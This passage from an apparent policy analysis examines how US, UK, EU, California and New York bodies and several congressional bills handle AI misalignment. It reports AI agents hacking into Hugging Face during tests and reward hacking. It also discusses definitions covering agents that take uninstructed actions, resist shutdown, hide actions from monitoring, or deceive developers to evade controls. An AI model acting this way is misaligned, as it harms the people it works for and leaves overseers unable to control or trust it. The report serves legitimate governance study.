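The incidents had more effect on Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used them to demand a vote on their bill for federal assessment of AI systems. They wrote that the hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes two more bipartisan bills that their sponsors were promoting again, and notes that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. His examples are the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

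This fits Kingdon's theory fairly well, because the proposals existed before they got attention. The timing fits less well, because the burst of activity came in September, about seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure but within days of the employees' public warnings. It is hard to know whether Congress would have responded to either the incidents or the warnings alone.

Nothing passed before the elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and indicated that the House would not act before a six-week recess. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

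In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they will take control in January 2027. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative, had already proposed creating a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. These could matter even if no bill passes, because a committee that can demand documents would weaken AI companies' control over what the public learns.

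The elections did not show clear voter support for action on misalignment. Candidates talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, so Congress may find it easier to pass a law about children or jobs than one about what AI agents do on their own. An agency could therefore receive a new AI mandate that leaves out misalignment.

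### One large event or many small ones

So far misalignment has produced many small events. Marcus cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Such figures are hard to interpret, and an official could make the problem look tiny or alarming by choosing which one to cite. Anthropic found four serious cases in about 481 million transcripts, while the UK institute saw unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In most of Anthropic's transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, whereas in the 43 runs it was asked to hack something and had internet access.

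Small events give researchers time to learn without a catastrophe having to happen first, but they are scattered among many agencies. The Education Department checked its website and found no sign of impact. The Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that the agents had not obtained nonpublic information. The Philadelphia police looked up one tip in a spam folder. Each response was sensible for its own case, but none required anyone to ask why models from the same company kept doing such things. Unless one agency collects the cases, agencies could handle hundreds more without any of them changing its mission.

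A single large event would be much harder to ignore. Suppose an AI agent shut down a hospital network for a week and patients died. Congress would probably act quickly, but the event would also look like a cyberattack, and cybersecurity agencies would have proposals ready. As with the FBI after September 11, an existing agency could receive the powers and money it already wanted, while the model's behavior might get little attention. A large event is therefore more likely to change some agency, but not necessarily in a way that addresses misalignment. The event might also be a loss of control that people could not reverse, in which case it would be too late for an agency to prevent the harm.

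An incident in ordinary commercial use, with all the safeguards switched on, would change this assessment the most. It would be hard to blame on careless testing, and if it hurt people whom the public could name, it would meet most of Birkland's conditions. Evidence that a company had hidden a serious case would probably help the supporters of a reporting law. If a year or two passed without serious incidents after companies isolated their tests, the security explanation would look more plausible, and existing cybersecurity agencies might be enough. The other conditions would look more likely if Trump signed a bill on testing AI systems, or if a few dozen alignment researchers left the companies for government jobs and stayed.

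## How existing government bodies have treated misalignment so far

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests AI models, and both started in 2023 as AI safety institutes. Lawmakers have also given parts of the misalignment problem to the European Commission, California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator, which all have many other duties.

The five tests measure change in an agency that has older work to give up, so they suit the three host agencies well. The American and British institutes had no older work, so it is more useful to ask what share of their effort goes to misalignment and whether that share has grown.

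### The changing purpose of the US center

The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The institute tested models with its British counterpart and drafted guidelines on misuse. Misalignment was therefore never its main subject, even before "safety" was dropped from its name.

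In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the department adjusted the center's priorities so it could serve as industry's main point of contact in the government. The center's current mission, as stated on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes helping industry write voluntary standards and guarding against other countries' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Its national security evaluations of models are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

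Loss of control is not on that list. The words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, and after the break-in at Hugging Face an official could argue that misalignment is a demonstrable risk too. But an official who preferred to leave it out could point to the weak research on the more severe cases. The center's mission also includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in foreign systems. This mostly concerns sabotage, where the developer intended what the system does, although it sounds close to misalignment.

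Other documents from early 2026 suggest the same thing. In March the center presented five focus areas (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment could easily include misalignment. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quoted the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for the government to promote adding AI incidents to "existing incident response doctrine". That is close to a written instruction to absorb the problem. This approach makes sense when an AI system fails and disrupts a public service, since emergency staff already know how to restore services, but it makes less sense when the system works and does something nobody asked for.

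### "Super intelligence" as a new name for old work

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. That autumn CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

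Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. It does not change existing regulations. It also leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, a deadline that fell in late November.

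Some agencies followed the order almost at once. NIST staff edited the agency's June 2017 web page on artificial intelligence the day after the order. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), which misleadingly suggests that the government was working on superintelligence nine years ago. The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office and announced that existing programs would continue "uninterrupted". The most visible change there was on the website, where Vincent found that only two of the office's leaders were still named. The first items in CAISSI's mission text match the 2025 version nearly word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI". Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some other agencies still used the old term.

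The renaming meets none of the five tests. It could make misalignment harder to discuss, because researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass the best human minds in almost every field. In a federal document, "losing control of a superintelligence" could now refer to a current model filling in a form it shouldn't have, rather than to a possible catastrophe. A president might be more likely to fund a subject he has renamed, but the evidence for that would be a new budget.

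### A new category of incident

The best evidence that CAISSI changed is the guidance it published with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on October 16, two and a half weeks after the order. The guidance had little to do with the center's new name. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents.

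The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions break through limits that the operator set to keep the agents on their task or under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent that follows commands a hacker hid in a web page doesn't count. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Near-misses have a separate category.

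This definition is close to the meaning of misalignment, and it would help the cybersecurity agency that learns of an agent with a borrowed password. NIST explains that an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident is one in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, but an agent that makes unauthorized payments might cause a control incident without breaking into anything. The definition also covers agents that exploit a human mistake, such as a badly configured test, so an investigator can record a case without first deciding whether careless staff or the model is more to blame.

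The remedies are more conventional than the definition. The five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) come from existing cybersecurity practice, and many of the individual steps cite NIST's older cybersecurity framework. The steps include limiting what agents can reach, monitoring them, shutting down unwanted activity, and checking that containment works before restarting. None of the ten headings is about how a company trained the model, though a company that analyzed its evidence carefully might end up examining the training. The practices are voluntary, so a company can ignore them without penalty.

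The guidance adds a new category to an old framework, which goes beyond relabeling but falls short of a new mission. The center's other work is similarly mixed. Its research blog has a post on agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem closely related to the reward hacking behind the Hugging Face incident. But its next large document, open for comment until February 22, 2027, is about "uplift", or how much a system helps a person do something such as make a weapon, which is mainly a question about misuse.

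### Money, directors and reports

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). If each specialist cost $300,000 a year in pay and overhead, the budget would cover 33 people and no computing. Those people would also have to assess Chinese models, write standards and test for weapons risks. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI may test, has asked policymakers to give the center more money.

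The center nearly had an alignment specialist in charge. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done alignment research at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic, as director, but replaced him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official told the Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced Burns out after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of experience that had qualified him for it, and other alignment specialists at AI companies would have reason to wonder whether the government wants them.

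Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the center. He resigned on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face, though there is no evidence that the events were connected. His departure left the center without a permanent director during the months when misalignment was most in the news. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while still running the rest of NIST.

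In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems. The center had still published some work, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June; an item on its successor, released in August; and joint work with the British institute. But an agency can lose a lot by publishing selectively. The bureau chiefs Carpenter studied gained their freedom by showing a mixed group of supporters what they could do, and CAISI can't use unpublished findings to do the same.

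The secrecy also makes the most important test, the one about decisions, nearly impossible to apply. CAISI has a role in a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, CBS News reported. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders have no way to know whether the center has persuaded a company to delay or retrain a misaligned model.

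### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a story in The Information that Reuters repeated in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

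Critics worry that the White House could soften or withhold findings that embarrass AI companies. This is a reasonable worry, because the administration relies mostly on those companies to police themselves. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check compliance. A report that a leading American model had escaped its limits would suggest the pact wasn't working.

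Others think the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. FEMA's history partly supports this, since James Lee Witt's closeness to President Clinton helped him change the agency quickly. But Witt ran FEMA himself and wanted a particular change, while CAISI has an acting director with another full-time job. The center also wasn't established by statute, so a president can easily reorganize it. A House bill would establish it in law.

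Both predictions could come true, since the center could have more influence in the White House while saying less in public. So far the evidence is stronger for the loss of independence. No budget increase was announced with the new reporting lines, and the center had already stopped issuing reports on some models. If Cairncross, a cybersecurity official, helps to supervise the center, its findings on misbehaving agents will probably be presented to the president as a cybersecurity problem.

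CAISSI has mostly absorbed misalignment into its work on security and misuse, with the October guidance as the main exception. The case for a redefined mission would be much stronger if the center got the staff to investigate control incidents itself and published its findings.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and gave it a new team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. From the name and announcement alone, one might have expected work on misalignment to shrink.

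The UK AI Security Institute's work on misalignment grew after it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Before the change, it had tested whether models could carry out long tasks on their own, and it had begun to study how a developer could make a structured argument that a system is safe. Two months after the change, it published RepliBench, which tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining computing power and getting hold of its own files. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that started with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by early 2026. Its staff also study AI control, or ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

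The institute does well on most of the tests. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, did alignment research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its alignment specialists help decide what it studies, which gives them more say than biologists usually had at the Army Corps of Engineers.

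The institute is weaker on decisions, since it is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. Companies give it access voluntarily, and some of the Alignment Project's money comes from AI companies whose models the institute tests. Still, in August 2026 the institute publicly raised concerns about its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to please the industry or protect its own image.

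The British government founded the institute to study dangers like misalignment, so its work on the problem does not strictly redefine its mission. The money and staff it now puts into misalignment are better evidence for the views that a new problem needs a new agency and that hiring matters. The American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and their work on misalignment then diverged.

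### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024, inside its digital policy department. The office had more than 125 staff by 2025. One of its original five units works on AI safety, while others fund research and encourage companies to use AI. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly combined promotion and regulation, so European officials could face some of the same conflicts.

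The EU's AI Office has far more legal power than the American or British AI institute. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The act's preamble mentions unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

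A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details the act's requirements, and companies can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under the code, companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, including whether it deceives people or pursues goals that nobody intended. They send the results to the AI Office before the model goes on sale.

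Staff at the office therefore regularly read these reports and decide whether a company has taken loss of control seriously enough, a task no European official had a few years ago. The office needs people who can spot a weak argument, and the Commission has tried to buy some of this expertise through contracts worth about €9 million, one part of which is for loss of control. Contractors can run good tests, but they don't sit in the meetings where officials decide whether to open a case.

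The code also requires companies to report some incidents quickly, such as a serious cybersecurity breach, which they must report within five days. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would seem to qualify, but the law is less clear if the agents are unreleased models in an internal test, because the act mainly covers models on the European market.

It is too early to say whether the AI Office has redefined its mission. At least one of its units passes the test on daily tasks. But by December 2026 the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time for a contested case. A fine or an order over loss of control, issued before anyone had been injured, would be good evidence of a new mission. If its cases are mostly about copyright and missing paperwork, which the act also covers and which are easier to prove, that would match what Biber's theory of measurable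 goals predicts.

### California's Office of Emergency Services

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Since January 1, 2026, it has also been responsible for receiving reports of dangerous AI incidents under SB 53, a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

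SB 53 refers to loss of control directly, but its definition of an incident is narrow. A developer has to report four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk actually causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
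3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Most of the 2026 agent incidents probably fall outside all four kinds that companies must report. The companies reported no deaths or injuries, and none of the incidents came near $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind might cover some of what OpenAI's agents did, but a lawyer could argue that finding a flaw in shared software is not deception, or that passing a hacking test does not show a greater risk of catastrophe. CAISSI's definition would cover many more of the incidents, but reporting to CAISSI is voluntary.

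California may learn more from the summaries that another part of SB 53 requires. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also publish plans that cover a model getting around human oversight inside the company. The Hugging Face incident started inside a company, so a careful reader of these summaries might notice a problem before it reached anyone outside it.

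But the law does not require the office to employ such a reader. It must set up a way to receive reports, keep the summaries confidential and, starting in 2027, publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies. The state attorney general, not the emergency office, can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The office also houses California's cybersecurity center, which would be the easiest place to send a report about an agent that broke into a computer. This design favors absorption, because an emergency office is good at passing on warnings and coordinating help, and SB 53 does not require it to cut back its other work to study AI models.

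### New York's Department of Financial Services

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. The final version follows California's approach, so it will probably miss many of the cases that California's law misses.

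The act creates an office for AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already has some useful practices, though it seems an odd place to deal with misalignment. Since 2017, banks have had to report cybersecurity incidents to it within 72 hours. It charges the companies it supervises for the cost of supervision, and the new office can do the same with AI developers. It also took on a new technology in 2015, when it began licensing cryptocurrency businesses.

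Those habits could lead to absorption too. Bank examiners check whether a company has the right policies and follows them, and an AI developer could pass such an examination even if its model behaves badly. The new office can write rules and must publish an annual report, so it has more latitude than California's emergency office. A lot will depend on whom it hires. AI researchers' salaries are high for a state government, though they may be less unusual for a department that already competes with Wall Street for staff.

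The table sets the five bodies side by side.

| | US CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | California emergency office | New York financial regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily tasks | Mostly security, misuse and foreign models | Includes alignment and control research | Reads companies' assessments of loss of control | Receives reports | Begin in 2027 |
| Professions | Technical staff, but no alignment specialist in charge | More than 100 technical staff | Mixed, with some expertise bought in | No specialists required by law | Depends on hiring |
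| Money | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget | Small next to disaster work | Fees from AI developers |
| Promotion | Acting director | Alignment researcher as chief scientist | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Decisions | Mostly hidden from the public | No power to stop a release | Can fine companies since August 2026 | Attorney general enforces the law | None yet |
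| Result | Mostly absorption | New agency with this mission from the start | Too early to tell | Probably absorption | Too early to tell |

None of the host agencies has yet given up any noticeable part of its old work for misalignment. California's first annual summary will be an early test of the laws. If it includes few or no incidents from 2026, despite the break-ins that developers disclosed that year, the legislature will have good reason to widen the definition of an incident.

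## Which designs for AI governance make use of these conditions

Several bills in the US Congress would give an agency legal duties on misalignment, which CAISSI handles only through voluntary guidance. The bills assign these duties to different departments, each of which would bring its own habits to the problem. None of the four bills below had become law by early December 2026. They all lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

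### Where four US bills would put misalignment

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would have the Department of Homeland Security handle AI incidents through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems would have to keep the ability to suspend or shut down those systems. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. After such an incident, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step, and a company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day.

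A covered incident doesn't have to injure anyone. The definition includes a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. But it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and most of the serious 2026 agent incidents began in tests. OpenAI could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face was part of a structured test. The department could answer that a real company's servers are not part of any test, and the bill doesn't settle the matter. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain why the bill doesn't address such a case.

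The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have NIST, part of the Commerce Department, write standards for finding every AI agent on an organization's network, verifying who built it, monitoring it and revoking its access (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). NIST would have a year to write them, and they would be voluntary for most organizations other than federal contractors (Sabin, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

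The proposal treats an agent much like an unknown laptop on the office network. The monitoring would cover agents that exceed their approved limits, so it could catch some misalignment. But the announcement cites the Hugging Face case as evidence that AI systems "are being used to hack organizations", wording that suggests a person directed them. The proposal's backers include network security companies, and an executive at one, Infoblox, praised it for treating the discovery of agents as "foundational cybersecurity". The sponsors' summary includes nothing about how developers train their models.

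Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, deals with misalignment most directly. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department to measure loss of control and "scheming", which means deceiving people by hiding abilities or undermining oversight. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

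The bill is weaker than it may look, because it bars a company from releasing a model only if the company stays out of the testing program. If a model did badly in the tests, the Energy Department could report the results to the company and to Congress, but it could not block the model. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has large computers and staff used to secret work, and it would probably be good at finding out what a model can do under hard testing. It would see less of how agents behave in ordinary use, and it might prefer testing for weapons risks, which the bill also covers and its staff already understand.

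Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISSI into law and give it a fourth name. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center would need a company's consent to publish information it shared, and governments could not use that information to regulate the company. Companies might share more on those terms, but the center would remain a tester that depends on their goodwill.

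| Bill | Host agency | Last recorded step | What the host would tend to see | What it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Introduced July 2026 | Break-ins and threats to infrastructure | Causes in training; possibly anything that starts in a test |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Commerce (NIST) | Introduced September 2026 | Unknown agents on a network | Why a known agent misbehaves |
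| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025 | Abilities under hard, often classified testing | Behavior in ordinary use |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Commerce (the testing center) | Approved by a House committee, June 2026 | Results from models that companies choose to share | Whatever companies keep back |

None of these hosts would have to give up any existing work. Choosing a better department would help somewhat, but the powers, staff and procedures that come with the duty probably matter more. Five design features stand out because each uses something that has helped change agencies before.

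### Powers that take effect after a defined event

After a disaster, lawmakers have little time to act and tend to pass whatever is ready. They can avoid the rush by granting an agency powers in advance that it can use only after a defined event. Disaster relief already works roughly like this, since a president who declares a disaster can release federal aid without a new act of Congress.

The Kill Switch Act follows this pattern, as does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a separate bill from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order, which the secretary could renew, would last 90 days. The secretary could act before any harm, whereas Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident.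 But the secretary would have to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and such a risk would be hard to show for any of the 2026 cases.

Before 1993, FEMA had the power to send aid but often waited for a state to ask. The same could happen under both bills, which leave the decision to a cabinet secretary who may prefer to do nothing. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, raises the opposite worry, that the Trump administration would decide when to shut down a model. Both bills let companies challenge an order in court, which offers some protection against misuse but doesn't help if the secretary fails to act.

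These powers also apply to companies and don't change the agency itself. The Kill Switch Act authorizes no money or staff for CISA. Congress could write a trigger that changed the agency too. For instance, three confirmed control incidents in a year could release a reserve fund that the agency could spend only on alignment specialists. That would guard against the delay the FBI had after September 11, when it got new powers quickly but took longer to get analysts. None of these bills has such a trigger, and adding one would give officials who disliked the new work a reason to confirm fewer incidents.

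### Incident reports and an independent investigator

Misalignment has so far caused many small incidents, and the public learned about most of them from the companies responsible. Mandatory reporting would collect these cases in one place, and an outside investigator could look for a common cause.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Members of the public could also send reports. The bill's list of incidents resembles the one in California's SB 53, except that a loss of control would count even if nobody got hurt. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so companies would at first decide what to report. It would also stop states from enforcing most of their own reporting rules for AI developers, probably including those in SB 53 and New York's RAISE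 Act.

One model for the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes but doesn't write the safety rules, so it can criticize the agency that does. None of these bills would create a public body like that for AI. The FRONTIER Act comes closest with private "independent verification organizations", which the Commerce Department would license. The largest developers would each have to hire one to assess their handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months, and the department could order an extra assessment after an incident.

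The verifiers would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They would also have a good reason to be frank, because a verifier whose client's model turned out to be unsafe would lose its license unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. But the company would choose and pay its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep a client may be less thorough.

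The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to solve this with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and decide which auditor examines which company. This goes further than the rules for company accounts, which let a public company pick its own accountants from firms registered with an oversight board. The main weakness is that paying the fees would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide might stay out. Congress could deal with that by requiring companies that sell to the government to be members. A related bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents, according to Sabin.

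The Three Mile Island inquiry is fairly good evidence for outside investigation, since Kemeny's commission soon found faults that the regulator had long tolerated. But Kemeny reported in public, after a widely known accident. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could redact the published assessments, and the department's first annual summary of incidents, due by January 2028, would leave out names. An investigator could therefore find a serious problem without drawing the public attention that has usually helped to change agencies.

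### A required analysis that only specialists can write

The National Environmental Policy Act brought biologists into agencies of engineers by requiring a report that the engineers couldn't write. Congress could bring in misalignment experts the same way. Before an agency bought an AI agent or approved its use in, say, air traffic control, it would have to publish an analysis of how the agent might act against its instructions and what would stop it. Network engineers probably couldn't write this analysis, so the agency would have to hire people who could.

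Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains part of this idea. It would require the Energy Department to send Congress a plan within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would have to analyze scheming and models' ability to copy themselves. The FRONTIER Act has a smaller version. If the commerce secretary has published methods for judging catastrophic risk, the department must apply them in a written technical assessment before the secretary makes the finding required for a final order. The secretary can avoid this requirement by not publishing any methods.

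Many of the Army Corps of Engineers' early environmental impact statements were superficial and few projects changed much, which suggests that similar analyses of AI misalignment would have modest effects. Specialists also need to see a plan early, before the agency signs the contract for an AI agent or before the developer finishes training a new model. Environmental groups could sue over a bad statement. Someone would need a similar right to challenge an analysis of misalignment, but it isn't obvious who, since the people at risk from an AI agent usually don't know it exists.

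There are also too few specialists to write the reports. If 24 federal agencies each hired five alignment specialists, they would need 120, a fifth of the number of people McAleese estimates work in technical AI safety. Agencies would more likely give the work to cybersecurity staff or contractors, and the reports would come to resemble ordinary security reviews. It would be better to start with one agency and a few important decisions.

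### Protected money, hiring powers and terms of office

Specialists achieve little if they have no budget or if their director leaves after three months. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the testing center from 2027 to 2032, twice its current funding. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts.

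At $300,000 a year per specialist, $20 million would pay for about 66 people and $100 million for about 333. The larger sum would be hard to spend on alignment alone because the field is so small. Much of it would probably go to the center's work on cybersecurity and Chinese models. Congress could prevent this by reserving a share for misalignment. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

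An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, was more generous in some respects. According to ArcaMax, it would have given the center $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from licensing verifiers, and higher pay for experts. But it would have ended the center's authorities after three years. Boin and colleagues found that agencies with a built-in end date are more likely to close. An end date also gives specialists a reason not to leave a secure job to join the center. Hawley and Blumenthal's program would expire too, but after seven years.

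A fixed term could protect a director who annoyed the industry or the president, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't include one. The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security to run the system. Even a fixed term may not protect a director much. The FBI director has a ten-year term, and President Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken independent agencies further. It cites *Slaughter*, about the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes.

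This is one of its reasons for relying on private auditors. The argument is reasonable, but a president who can dismiss the head of an agency could presumably also dismiss the head of the clearinghouse that assigns the auditors. Industry fees and a legal basis in statute are probably stronger protections than a term of office, because changing them requires a new law.

### A formal say for a second body

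FERC, which licenses dams, changed its decisions after Congress gave wildlife agencies a formal part in them. Giving other agencies a formal part in decisions is the best-supported of the five features, and the AI bills use it the least.

Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order. The bill doesn't require the department to follow their advice or explain why it didn't. The FRONTIER Act requires the commerce secretary to consult the under secretary for AI security, but explicitly doesn't require the under secretary's agreement. FERC, by contrast, needs a legal reason to reject a wildlife agency's recommendation.

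The FRONTIER Act does better with the states. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and they could sue developers that broke the reporting rules. Because the attorneys general don't work for the president, at least some would probably enforce the law even under an administration that didn't want to.

A closer copy of FERC's arrangement would have Homeland Security decide when to suspend a model and CAISSI recommend what the developer must fix before the model can be used again. Homeland Security would have to accept each recommendation or reject it in writing. Waiting for a second opinion could be dangerous before a shutdown, but much less so before a restart. The arrangement would fail if CAISSI had nobody who could write good recommendations, which might well be the case at its present size. The two bodies might also learn to avoid disagreeing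 in public, especially since both answer to the same president. Agencies that reviewed each other's water projects once did the same.

### Proposals for a separate AI agency

Some people would give the whole problem to a new agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems, and later that year Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent oversight body. Their current bill is more cautious. It would have the Energy Department send Congress a plan suggesting any necessary changes in federal oversight, and it lists a new office, a new agency and extra funding as examples.

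This order of events has some merit. Congress would design the agency knowing more about what it had to do, and the testing program would have trained some people who could move there. But the Energy Department would be writing the recommendation, and few departments recommend giving away their own programs.

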